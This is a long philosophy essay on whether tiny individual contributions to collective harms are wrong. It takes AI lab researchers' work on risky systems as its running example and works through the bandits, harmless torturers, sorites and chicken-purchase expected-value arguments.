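# Moral responsibility for tiny individual contributions to collective technological risk

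## What does it mean to contribute a tiny part to a large harm?

A collective harm is one that many people's acts produce together, though no single act seems to change it. Climate change is the usual example, since the planet will warm just as much whether or not one driver stays at home. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether that driver does anything wrong, and if so why. The same question now applies to people who build artificial intelligence. Thousands of engineers and researchers work on systems that many of them think could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and almost any one of them could quit without visibly changing what gets built. Does such a person do wrong by continuing, and how much blame would they bear if the catastrophe happened?

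On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly put a version of this question to other AI lab researchers. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models. In a thread on X, which Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon ended the thread with questions for other lab researchers, including whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

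People who contribute a tiny part to a large harm can raise what philosophers call the inefficacy objection, that an act cannot be wrong for its effects if the outcome would be the same without it. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky sorts the replies into two groups. Some philosophers argue that the single act does make a difference, or at least might. Others grant that it makes none but argue that there is still a reason not to do it.

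The colleagues who stayed did not dispute the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's reply, which appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), went on to say that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, gave two reasons why developers carry on: commercial incentives, and the belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. Marks stays in the hope that safety research will make extinction less likely. (That reason is harder for a pretraining researcher to borrow. Pretraining is capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful,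 as opposed to safer.)

Coxon's case does not fit well with critics' accusation that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours incumbents. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he left after four months, two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that, as far as he had seen, Anthropic had not compromised safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a race would force it to cut corners later. The 100 million views of his post are not evidence of how seriously to take his warning. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views.

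Others shared Coxon's doubts. By November, more than two dozen sources had described internal debates at both companies to Mills (2026), who reported them in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The sources are anonymous and "many" is imprecise, so the share of staff with such doubts is unclear, but some of the people doing the work plainly have them and continue anyway.

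Pretraining is a good example of work in which one person's part is hard to see. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* defines it as the stage of building a model that consists of feeding it enormous datasets to raise its raw capability. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, then software compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. This repeats over trillions of fragments. No individual could run it alone. Some staff collect and clean the text, while others design the network, write the software that spreads the calculation over thousands of chips, test proposed changes on small trial models, or watch the main run overnight in case the hardware fails. A very good month's work by one of them might only make the same model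 slightly cheaper to train.

### One bean from each plate

Much of the modern discussion goes back to a 1975 paper by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Its best-known passage is a story about bandits, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes and eats one villager's lunch. This version poses no puzzle, because each bandit has left a particular villager hungry.

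The next week the bandits come back, this time with qualms. They notice that each lunch has 100 beans, and that the pleasure of eating a single bean is too slight to detect. So instead of taking one plate, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They eat all the beans and leave, in Glover's words, "pleased to have done no harm".

In both weeks, each bandit eats 100 of the 10,000 beans, and a hundred villagers get no lunch. Glover concluded that when contributions too small to notice add up to a harm, each should count as a fraction of the smallest harm that people can notice, rather than as zero. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, gives this rule under Glover's name for it, the principle of divisibility. By that rule, each bandit did one lunch's worth of harm in the second week, just as in the first.

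The story is persuasive, but two of its features make it easier than most real cases. The villagers lose exactly what the bandits eat, so the size of each bandit's share is clear. Harm from pollution doesn't always add up this way, and the risk from a new technology may not either. The bandits also planned the second raid together, and a reader may well be condemning the plan rather than the taking of the beans. Suppose instead that a hundred strangers pass through the village one after another, each unaware of the others, and each takes a bean from every plate. The villagers end up just as hungry, but it is much less obvious that the first stranger did something as bad as stealing a lunch.

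### Three ways to be tiny

"It makes no difference whether I do it" can mean at least three things, and people who say it often shift between them.

It can mean that each contribution has a small effect, which is the bandits' excuse. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives an industrial version, in which a factory's chimney is so tall that the wind scatters its toxins over a whole country and nobody breathes in more than a single molecule from it. There are thousands of such factories, and together they make many people ill. Each owner's toxins do reach people, but in amounts too small for anyone to notice. Glover uses the term "discrimination threshold" for the point below which people cannot tell one amount from another.

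Contributing a tiny part can also mean having only a small chance of making a difference, as with a vote. Elections have what Glover calls an absolute threshold, such as the first vote above half. A ballot has an enormous effect if it carries a candidate over that threshold and no effect otherwise. In a survey article that the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses, Nefsky distinguishes this situation from one in which an act has a chance of making only a very tiny difference. The distinction matters because the two excuses need different answers. Answering the voter requires estimating the probability that the ballot decides the election and multiplying it by the stakes. Probability theory can't answer the bandit, because one has to show that a loss nobody can feel is a loss at all.

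It can also mean that someone else would have done the same. Glover's example is a chemist who considers a job in a chemical weapons laboratory and reasons that someone else will take it if he or she doesn't. This is usually called pre-emption, and it doesn't depend on the act being small. Glover also discusses Bernard Williams's case in which a captain invites Jim to shoot one villager and will otherwise shoot that villager and nineteen more. Killing a person is not a tiny act, but that villager dies whatever Jim decides.

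A pretraining researcher who finds a way to train the next model with 1% less computation could offer all three excuses at once. The saving is small, it is very unlikely to be what makes some future system dangerous, and a colleague or rival lab might soon have found the same method. Each of these points might be true, but each needs its own evidence: a measurement of the saving, an estimate of the point at which a system becomes dangerous, and a guess about how fast others are progressing. A researcher who switches to another excuse whenever one is challenged never has to provide any of this evidence.

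Glover also warns that the word "small" can mislead. A gift to famine relief can keep one person alive even if it makes no significant difference to the famine as a whole. Glover calls it a size illusion to conclude that such a gift makes no significant difference to anyone. The illusion grows more tempting as the total grows, because any individual's part looks like nothing against a large enough disaster.

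### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

Whether an act is wrong is a separate question from how much the person who did it is to blame, which also depends on what the person knew, intended and was free to do. Kagan opens with a case in which a factory owner releases poisonous waste into a stream, although there are safer ways to get rid of it, and a girl in the village below drinks the water and dies. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, would say the act was wrong because things would have gone better had the owner acted differently. If a supplier had mislabelled the drums and the owner had every reason to think they held clean water, the consequentialist would still call the act wrong, but few people would blame the owner much.

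Blame depends partly on what a person understands, which has an uncomfortable implication for the labs. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them well. If that is accurate, two engineers could do identical work at the two companies, and the one who had thought more about the stakes would be more to blame, because ignorance would partly excuse the other. Ignorance excuses less when someone avoids thinking about a risk because the thought is unwelcome. An engineer's own estimate of the danger therefore affects how much they are to blame, even if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

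A person can also owe something for a harm without having been at fault. Nefsky discusses an example from the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, in which two friends go on a picnic and one ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it while the other fetches drinks from the car. The friend at the car did nothing wrong. Kutz thinks this friend still owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or a share of the cost, because the picnic belonged to both of them. Nefsky accepts that Kutz may be right, but replies that this does little to answer the inefficacy objection, because showing that a member of a group is answerable for what the group did doesn't show that the member ought to have acted otherwise.

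All of this concerns what has already been done. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make something happen or prevent it, and a person can have it without being to blame for anything. A passer-by who finds a child drowning in a pond, for example, has a duty to help. Coxon's last question was largely an appeal to this kind of responsibility, because it suggested that researchers could "call for different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down. Someone could accept that appeal and still think that nobody at either company has done anything wrong so far.

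### Expected value and the example engineer

The standard way to measure a risk is to calculate its expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a haulage firm asks a driver to take a truck with worn brakes downhill through a village. There is a 1% chance that the brakes fail, and if they do, five people die. The expected harm of the trip is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 deaths. A hundred such trips would kill five people on average, though any one trip would most likely kill no one.

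If the truck would otherwise stay in the yard, the driver adds the whole 0.05 expected deaths by accepting the job. This is the gross expected harm, which assumes that nobody takes the driver's place. But suppose there is an 80% chance that the firm would find another, equally competent driver. Then refusing still leaves an expected harm of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 deaths, so accepting adds only 0.01. This is the expected marginal harm, which takes other people's reactions into account. The gross figure is five times the marginal one, even though the driver does the same thing in both cases.

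As an example, an imaginary engineer does AI capabilities work and is one of 10,000 people whose joint work carries a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected harm of the whole project is 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million deaths. Dividing this equally among the 10,000 people gives the average harm, which is 80,000 deaths each. Dividing the risk instead gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everybody, which sounds much smaller but is the same expected harm.

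All the figures in this example are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The 10% is at least similar to estimates from people in the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports researchers giving odds of catastrophe of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. However, none of these people was estimating the risk from one group of 10,000 engineers. Hubinger's figure, for instance, is for AI as a whole. The example also leaves out any good the engineers' work might do, as well as everyone not yet born. A reader who thinks the risk is nearer 0.1%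 can divide the results by a hundred, which still leaves 800 expected deaths per engineer.

The weak point is the division by 10,000. Kagan objects to assigning shares this way. A person can belong to a group that brings about something bad without their own act having bad results, or any results, so a share of the total doesn't show how much difference one member makes. With the bandits, the share and the difference match because the total loss is the sum of the beans each bandit takes. For the example engineer, they match only if removing one engineer would lower the risk by one ten-thousandth of the total, and the stipulated figures don't guarantee that.

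## Can a harm be made up of acts that harm nobody?

A villager who loses a bean has one bean fewer whether or not they notice, so it makes sense to add up what each bandit took. It is less clear that pain works this way, because a change too small for someone to feel may not be a change in their pain at all. If it isn't, a thousand people could together cause agony although none of them hurt anybody.

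Derek Parfit invented the standard example, which Sanchez (2014) quotes in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers inflicted severe pain on one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. The victims end up in as much pain as before, but no torturer makes "any victim's pain perceptibly worse".

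Parfit (1984) also described a case about relieving pain in *Reasons and Persons*. His version has a thousand wounded men, but later writers mostly use Nefsky's larger one, in which 10,000 men in a desert suffer from intense thirst and 10,000 people nearby each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart that will take the water to the men, who will each get an equal share. All the pints together would end the men's thirst, but a single pint adds only a ten-thousandth of a pint to each man's share. That is about a drop, which seems too little to change how anybody feels.

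Parfit thought it obvious that the torturers act wrongly and that the people with water ought to pour it in. He therefore concluded that effects can make an act right or wrong even if nobody affected could notice them. One possible explanation is that pain can get worse by amounts too small to feel, in which case each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms that add up to a serious one. Another is that each torturer's act harms nobody but is wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

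The book emphasized sets of acts, but in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit took this back, writing that "the mistake was mine". One of his reasons concerns a torturer's innocent nephew, who visits on a holiday when nobody else is working and gets the chance to press the button once. His press has exactly the same effect as a torturer's press on an ordinary day. Parfit thinks the nephew could not press with a clear conscience, as he could if only the group's effect made pressing wrong. Suppose the machines are already half primed, and the uncle explains that lightning did it. Parfit asks how it could matter to the nephew's choice whether the current came from lightning or from the uncle's colleagues, when the effect on the victims is the same.

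This depends entirely on the idea that pain can become imperceptibly worse. Parfit said he believed it but did not defend it in the draft.

### Kagan's thousand switches

Kagan finds imperceptible pain hard to take seriously, and tries to show that we don't need the idea. In his version, a single victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels nothing with all the switches off and terrible pain with all of them on. Suppose that no switch makes a difference the victim can perceive. Asked "Are you in pain?" with no switches on, the victim says no. With one switch on, the answer must still be no, because a different answer would mean that the victim had perceived a difference. The same is true of each further switch, so with all thousand on, the victim would be in agony and still answer no. That is absurd, so at least one switch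 must make a perceptible difference.

On Kagan's view, the change at that switch can be slight rather than a jump from comfort to pain. The victim might hesitate for a moment, or report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Settings 66 and 67 might even feel the same when the victim compares them directly, yet only 67 might feel different from no current at all. If Kagan is right, anyone who flips a switch risks making the pain worse.

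Others had used similar reasoning before him. In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) discussed the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle about a self-torturer, who wears a device that delivers a current and receives a large payment each time she turns it up by one imperceptible notch. Every notch looks worth taking, but she ends up in such pain that she would gladly return all the money, and pay extra, to be back where she started, as Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman explain in *Vague Projects*. Arntzenius and McCarthy argued that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong and applied their diagnosis to cases like Parfit's. The whole series plainly makes her worse off, which could not happen if no single notch did. In the group cases, a different person turns the dial each time.

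### What if "in pain" is vague?

Nefsky replies that this reasoning has the form of a very old paradox. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no amount of wheat is a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to vague words, such as "heap", "bald" and "tall", which have no clear boundary. Few people conclude that the loss of one particular hair must make a man bald. If "in pain" is vague in the same way, the victim can go from no pain to agony without any single switch changing him from not in pain to in pain.

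Barnett's *No Free Lunch* quotes Nefsky's complaint that her opponents present a sorites argument "as though it were a simple reductio proof", which refutes a claim by deriving an absurdity from it. According to Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023), Nefsky thinks we should confront the sorites as a paradox rather than use it to refute a view. Kagan can answer that his argument is about what the victim reports, and that the report must change at some definite switch even if "pain" is vague. Nefsky grants this but asks why a change in the report should be a perfect sign of a change in the sensation.

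She illustrates the doubt with a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time. Once it is close to a kilovolt, some fluctuation in the machine or its surroundings might make the meter jump at any moment, so it would be a mistake to attribute the jump to the last nanovolt. A victim's first "yes" might also be due to a chance fluctuation.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that this confuses the latest increase with the one that made the difference. If we hold the fluctuation at that moment fixed, there is still some lowest voltage at which the meter would have jumped. The nanovolt that reached that voltage may have been added earlier, but without it the meter would not have moved. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell calls this mistake the fluctuation fallacy. An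 outcome can depend on luck without being indeterminate. This is a good answer about the meter but a weaker one about the victim, because it shows only that some switch changed the report, and Nefsky had asked whether reports track pain.

Chappell's accusation of "verbal vagueness" addresses that more directly. Nefsky suggests that an overfished lake may have no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't. Chappell replies that only the word "healthy" is vague, and that the population's prospects get gradually worse as anglers take more fish. He thinks pain also comes in degrees, and that the degree matters whatever we call it. A commenter on the 2013 post objected that perhaps what matters is being *noticeably* in more pain, which is itself vague. Chappell answered that someone who is bad at comparing their own sensations could feel considerably more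 pain without reporting it, and that this would still be bad for them. That seems right for a considerable increase, but the dispute is about increases that nobody could detect by any comparison, and Chappell admits that he has no knock-down argument.

He also warns against generalising from the first step. The first switch on Kagan's machine may well do nothing, but that is no evidence that the 778th does nothing to a person already in pain.

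Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, a result Nefsky would not like. One theory holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. Another gives borderline statements a value other than true or false. A third, supervaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. But none of these theories guarantees that anyone can perceive the threshold. Kagan held that only perceptible differences in pain matter, so such a threshold isn't enough to establish the harm his argument needs.

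### Barnett's free lunch

Barnett targets the claim that adding or removing one drop of water cannot change how much a thirsty person suffers, which he calls No Small Improvement. He tries to argue against it without using a sorites series or anyone's pain reports. He assumes the claim is true and then imagines moving water around.

Suppose 10,000 thirsty travellers have 5,000 pints of water to share, and their canteens can each hold one pint, or 10,000 drops. Suppose also that some distribution of the water relieves as much suffering as any other. At least 5,000 canteens must contain some water, because none holds more than a pint, so taking one drop from every canteen that isn't empty yields at least half a pint. By No Small Improvement, nobody who lost a drop suffers more. If the collected water goes to a traveller who needs it, that person suffers less. The new distribution therefore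 relieves more suffering than the original, which contradicts the assumption that no distribution could.

Barnett admits that there is a way out. People who think suffering is inherently imprecise can deny that any distribution is best. His staircase argument closes this exit. The travellers, who all feel thirst in the same way, stand on a staircase of 10,000 steps. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Then:

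1. The traveller on step 1 goes to the top, and everybody else moves down one step.
2. The traveller now at the top has 9,999 more drops and suffers much less.
3. Everyone else has one drop less and, by No Small Improvement, suffers no more than before.
4. If one person suffers less and nobody suffers more, the total suffering has fallen.
5. But the same canteens are on the same steps, with one traveller at each, and the travellers are alike. The total suffering cannot have fallen.

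Barnett gives up No Small Improvement to escape the contradiction. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, sharpen it with three people, Alice, Bob and Carla, who have three, two and one drops. They suppose for simplicity that a change of two drops affects a person's suffering and a change of one doesn't. Moving one drop from each of the other two to the person with the least therefore supposedly reduces suffering. After three such moves, everyone has as many drops as they started with, yet suffering has supposedly fallen three times.

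Nefsky's side could deny line 4 of Barnett's argument by arguing that a group's suffering can increase although no member's does. Carlson and colleagues point out that some mental states seem to work this way. A committee can become more confused when one member grows more confident in an eccentric view, though no member is more confused than before. If suffering were similar, the 9,999 travellers who moved down would together suffer more, which would cancel the gain at the top. People would also have a reason to pour in their pints even if no single man would feel better.

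Carlson and colleagues then argue that this cannot save No Small Improvement. Suppose 100 drops is the smallest amount that affects anyone, and two people, Dee and Ed, get 500 drops each. If Dee instead gets 600 and Ed gets 401, Dee suffers less and Ed, who lost only 99 drops, suffers the same, so there is less suffering. If each then gets 501, Ed gains 100 drops and Dee loses 99, so there is less suffering again. Together, the two changes reduce suffering by giving each person one extra drop, which was supposed to make no difference. With only two people, it is very hard to find a group whose suffering could have risen unnoticed.

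Nefsky could more promisingly give up the claim that one drop definitely makes no difference. Carlson and colleagues distinguish this from the weaker claim that it is never *true* that a drop makes a difference, which allows for cases where there is no fact either way. Line 3 of the staircase argument is then no longer secure, because it may be indeterminate whether the travellers who lose a drop suffer more. Nefsky could keep her main point, that no particular drop need cross a threshold, but she could no longer tell the person holding a pint that pouring it in would definitely change nothing.

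Barnett also claims too much when he concludes that the travellers will suffer more if one person keeps a pint back. As Carlson and colleagues note, refuting No Small Improvement shows only that *some* drop between none and 10,000 makes a difference. A particular pint might still make no difference.

### Small chances and small pains

Everyone would notice the catastrophe that AI researchers fear. One engineer's addition to its probability is imperceptible but can still be real. Parfit thought it plausible, though mistaken, to say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but not plausible to say that a very small chance is no chance. His example was a nuclear engineer who ignores any risk of one in a million, a mistake Chappell calls "rounding to zero". If 100 reactors each have 1,000 components, and each component has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the world runs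 the risk a million times in ten days.

With radiation, it is easy to confuse a small chance of harm with a small pain. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) begins with the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. Both killed people or made them ill, and allegedly had imperceptible, painless but slightly harmful effects on many others. If a dose of radiation gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, none of them feels anything at the time, but the expected result is one cancer, which the person who gets it will feel.

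For the example engineer, the argument that some step must matter needs no premise about perception. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is zero if none of the 10,000 engineers works and 10% if they all do. Write p(n) for the risk when n of them work. Then

[p(1) − p(0)] + [p(2) − p(1)] + … + [p(10,000) − p(9,999)] = 10%.

If every bracket were zero, the sum would be zero. At least one bracket must therefore be 1 in 100,000 or more. This looks like Kagan's argument, but it is only addition, and no vague word appears in it. It doesn't help to say that the risk responds only to large advances in AI, since enough small advances make a large one. (Chappell lists this too, as the "chunky" fallacy.)

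The word "dangerous" could still introduce vagueness. There may be no sharp line between a safe model and a dangerous one, just as there may be none between a healthy fish population and an unhealthy one. Chappell's answer is stronger here than it was for pain, because what matters is how likely the model is to kill people, not whether we call it dangerous. That probability may also be imprecise, and a researcher might only be able to say that it is between 5% and 20%. But the same addition works for every figure in that range, and even at 5% some engineer's step must add at least 1 in 200,000 to the risk.

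The addition doesn't show which engineer's step that is. The 10,000 steps could be equal, or a few could account for all the risk while the rest add nothing.

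## Is one person's expected harm equal to the average?

An engineer who cannot tell whether their own step is one of the dangerous ones can still ask how much harm to expect from it. The obvious guess is the average, an equal share of the total harm. Philosophers have mostly examined this guess using the example of buying chicken. The chicken industry is so large that one purchase seems to make no difference, but the industry would clearly shrink if millions of people stopped buying.

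The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer once claimed that each new vegetarian reduces the number of animals that factory farmers breed. Critics replied that an industry with millions of customers doesn't respond to the loss of one. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), Singer accepted this but argued that there must be thresholds at which the industry does respond. Suppose that one vegetarian in 10,000 brings demand below a threshold and saves 100,000 birds. Singer argued that a person with no idea whether they are that one has as strong a reason to give up chicken as if they were certain to save ten birds.

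Alastair Norcross gave the argument its best-known figures in *Puppies, Pigs, and People* (2004). He supposes that 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year, or 6.25 billion in all. The industry would not respond if one of them stopped, but it would have to respond to a large enough group. Norcross guesses, purely for illustration, that it breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year for every 10,000 people who stop. One person who stops then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds, and the expected number is

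1/10,000 × 250,000 = 25 birds a year,

which is exactly what that person used to eat. The guess of 10,000 doesn't affect the answer. If the industry responded only to groups of a million, the chance would be a hundred times smaller and the number of birds a hundred times larger.

Kagan applies the same reasoning to a single butcher, who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. He points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the buyer's place in line. If 67 people buy a chicken today, the 50th buyer could have walked past and the next customer would have triggered the second crate instead. Any one buyer could have spared 25 chickens by not buying if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, but not otherwise. A customer who knows nothing about the total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected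 effect is again one chicken.

### The general formula

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, give a formula that covers all these cases. Write H(k) for the harm that results if k people contribute, and P(k) for the probability that exactly k *other* people contribute. If k others do, one more person raises the harm from H(k) to H(k + 1). Nobody knows k in advance, so the formula weights each possible difference by its probability:

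expected effect = Σ P(k) × [H(k + 1) − H(k)]

The Σ means "add this up for every value of k". The formula assumes that only the number of contributors matters, not who they are, which is a safer assumption about people buying chickens than about engineers. The formula also leaves out pre-emption, because it assumes that the number of other contributors is the same whether or not this person joins in.

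Now suppose that there are at most N contributors, and that every number of others from 0 to N − 1 is equally likely. Each P(k) is then 1/N, and the expected effect is

(1/N) × {[H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(N) − H(N − 1)]}.

H(1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every other term except H(0) and H(N). This telescoping sum leaves [H(N) − H(0)]/N, the average harm. The result is the same whether the harm rises in equal steps or arrives all at once at some unknown step.

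People seldom have such flat beliefs. A shopper who did would think it just as likely that the rest of the country will buy no chickens this year as that it will buy nine billion. People usually have a rough idea of what others will do, and their probabilities cluster around it. The formula then gives the average steepness of H where the person expects the total to fall, which can be higher or lower than the average over the whole range.

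Flat beliefs over a much smaller range are sometimes enough. In Kagan's shop, there is a threshold every 25 purchases. A customer could be confident that the butcher sells between 200 and 400 chickens a day and still have no idea whether today's total will be a multiple of 25, so the expected effect is still about one chicken. The argument can fail when the range of totals someone considers possible is narrower than the gap between thresholds. In Kagan's own example, a caller proves to the customer that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today and that the butcher orders at multiples of 25. The customer then knows that buying one will do no harm, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist can't object to it.

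### Richard's T-shirts

Kagan treated that phone call as a rare exception. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) argues that we are often in much the same position without any call. His example is Richard, who sells paper T-shirts online. They cost so little to make that he doesn't mind waste. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month, and would print 25,000 the next time if he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and he sells the rest very cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove.

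So the 18,001st sale would cross a threshold and cause Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts. By Norcross's reasoning, a customer who buys one shirt should expect to cause about one extra shirt to be printed. But a customer who knows Richard's sales record knows that sales are nowhere near the threshold.

Assume that the customer's beliefs about other people's purchases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. Sales then fall between 14,000 and 16,000 about 95% of the time. One more purchase matters only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt, which is six standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about 1 in 82 billion. Multiplying by 5,000 gives an expected 0.00000006 extra shirts per purchase, or about one 16-millionth of a shirt.

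Budolfson concludes that the step to "1/n" is invalid. Even if n purchases would have some effect and nobody knows exactly how many people will buy, each buyer doesn't necessarily have a 1 in n chance of triggering it. The chance depends far more on the distance between the usual number of purchases and the threshold. Consequentialists often reply that when the chance of making a difference goes down, the size of the difference goes up. Budolfson answers that this reply works only if the size goes up in proportion, and for Richard's customers it plainly doesn't.

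The result is also very sensitive to how sure the customer is:

| Expected number of other buyers | Standard deviation | Expected extra shirts per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 500 | 0.00000006 |
| 15,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 15,000 | 1,500 | 0.18 |
| 17,500 | 500 | 2.4 |

Doubling the standard deviation makes the expected effect more than 300,000 times larger. In the last row, sales have risen close to the threshold, and a purchase causes more than twice as many shirts to be made as Norcross's reasoning suggests.

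Even the figure in the first row depends on the bell curve being right about very unlikely events. Suppose the customer allows a 1% chance that a celebrity wears the shirt, and that sales could then be anywhere from 10,000 to 30,000 with equal probability. That alone adds 0.01 × 1/20,000 × 5,000 = 0.0025 shirts, about 40,000 times the figure in the first row. This is still far less than one shirt, so Budolfson's objection to the 1/n step still holds. But to call the effect "essentially zero", as he does, someone has to be extremely confident that nothing odd will happen.

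### Does slack absorb one person's effect?

Richard's unsold shirts are a buffer, since they keep his usual sales away from the threshold. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have buffers at every stage. For example, a supermarket sells its out-of-date meat to a dog food plant, and so does the wholesaler that supplies it. These buffers can be smaller than Richard's. As long as each stage reliably has one, Budolfson argues, the chance that one purchase affects the number of animals at the far end of the chain quickly becomes almost infinitesimal.

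Budolfson adds that farmers may not respond even if the signal from one purchase reaches them. Suppose the purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent. He says ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford and accept whatever price they get. When conditions are bad, many of them feed the herd less instead of shrinking it. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the government buy all the available permits and graze the maximum number of cattle, so the number of permits determines the size of those herds.

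Budolfson himself points out that his argument has an odd implication for consequentialists. If he is right, factory farmers could deliberately produce and waste more animals until no single purchase affected production. This would cause even more suffering, yet it would make buying their chickens permissible.

Isaacs and colleagues reply that waste alone does not stop a purchase from affecting production. They imagine two shops. Frugalmart orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell next month, while ProdigalCo orders a thousand more than it expects to sell and throws away whatever is left. If a purchase raises either shop's sales forecast by one, that shop orders one more chicken. A single purchase from Richard makes no difference because he prints the same number of shirts whether he sells 14,000 or 16,000, not because he prints too many.

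They also deny that a long chain of suppliers weakens the effect of one person's purchase more than it weakens the average effect of many. Suppose each shop sends its orders to the wholesaler by carrier pigeon, and only one pigeon in ten arrives. The wholesaler then passes the orders on by skywriting, which also works one time in ten. One extra purchase has a 1% chance of getting through, and of a million extra purchases, 10,000 get through on average. If these losses left one purchase with almost no expected effect, the average effect of each of the million would be just as small.

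Isaacs and colleagues cite an estimate that production rises by about 0.76 chickens for each extra chicken that people buy. (The figure is below one because extra demand raises the price, which leads some other customers to buy less.) A million extra purchases, scattered across the United States over a week, should therefore lead farmers to raise about 760,000 more birds. If the first purchase had almost no expected effect, some later ones would need an unusually large effect to make up the total. But a million chickens is fewer than three extra per supermarket, and each supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if two more sales at one shop, or a few thousand in distant cities, made the next purchase there far more effective than the first.

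Their other argument doesn't require the effect to be so even. Production might respond to consumption in large, widely spaced jumps, but a shopper doesn't know where the country is in relation to them. Suppose the shopper expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens this year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The probability that the total falls within any particular window of one million chickens is then at most about 4%. Isaacs and colleagues prove that the expected effect of a single purchase can't be lower than the average over a million purchases by more than a small multiple of that percentage. If a million extra purchases never cause more than two million extra chickens, the multiple is two, and the expected effect is at least

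0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens.

They don't mean the figure literally, but it shows why Richard's customers are different. His next threshold is 3,000 sales away and would add 5,000 shirts. A window of 5,000 sales contains nearly all of a customer's probability, so the same calculation gives a lower bound below zero and doesn't rule anything out.

Even with quite strong evidence of a buffer, one person's expected effect can be sizeable. Isaacs and colleagues discuss the philosopher Andrew Chignell's fictional restaurant chain, which orders a million chickens a month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million chicken sandwiches. Sales have stayed within that range every month for ten years. They calculate that buying 20 sandwiches, or one chicken's worth, still causes the chain to order more than 0.08 extra chickens on average, presumably because ten years within the range doesn't make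 it very unlikely that sales will leave it next month.

### What someone would have to know

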